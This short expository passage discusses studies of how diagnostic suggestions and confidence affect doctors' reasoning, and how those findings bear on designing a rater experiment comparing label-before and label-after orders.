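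An experiment can support a claim of no effect only if the confidence intervals around the changes in both H and F are narrow. *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic reasoning* found no significant differences in accuracy among 39 interns, who were right in 57% of cases with a correct suggestion, 51% with an incorrect one and 46% with none. But the sample was too small to rule out effects that matter. Suggestions did reduce the number of alternative diagnoses the interns considered.

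The average can also hide differences between raters. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) found no clear and consistent effect of early suggestions on how doctors reasoned, although earlier studies had found that such suggestions improved accuracy. Confidence had a strong effect, and doctors who were confident in their first diagnosis looked for less information, evaluated it with more bias and changed their minds less often. A feature experiment could record how confident label-after raters are in their own descriptions before they see the label. If the confident raters rejected right labels much more often than the others, part of the difference between the two orders would come from attachment to their own answers.
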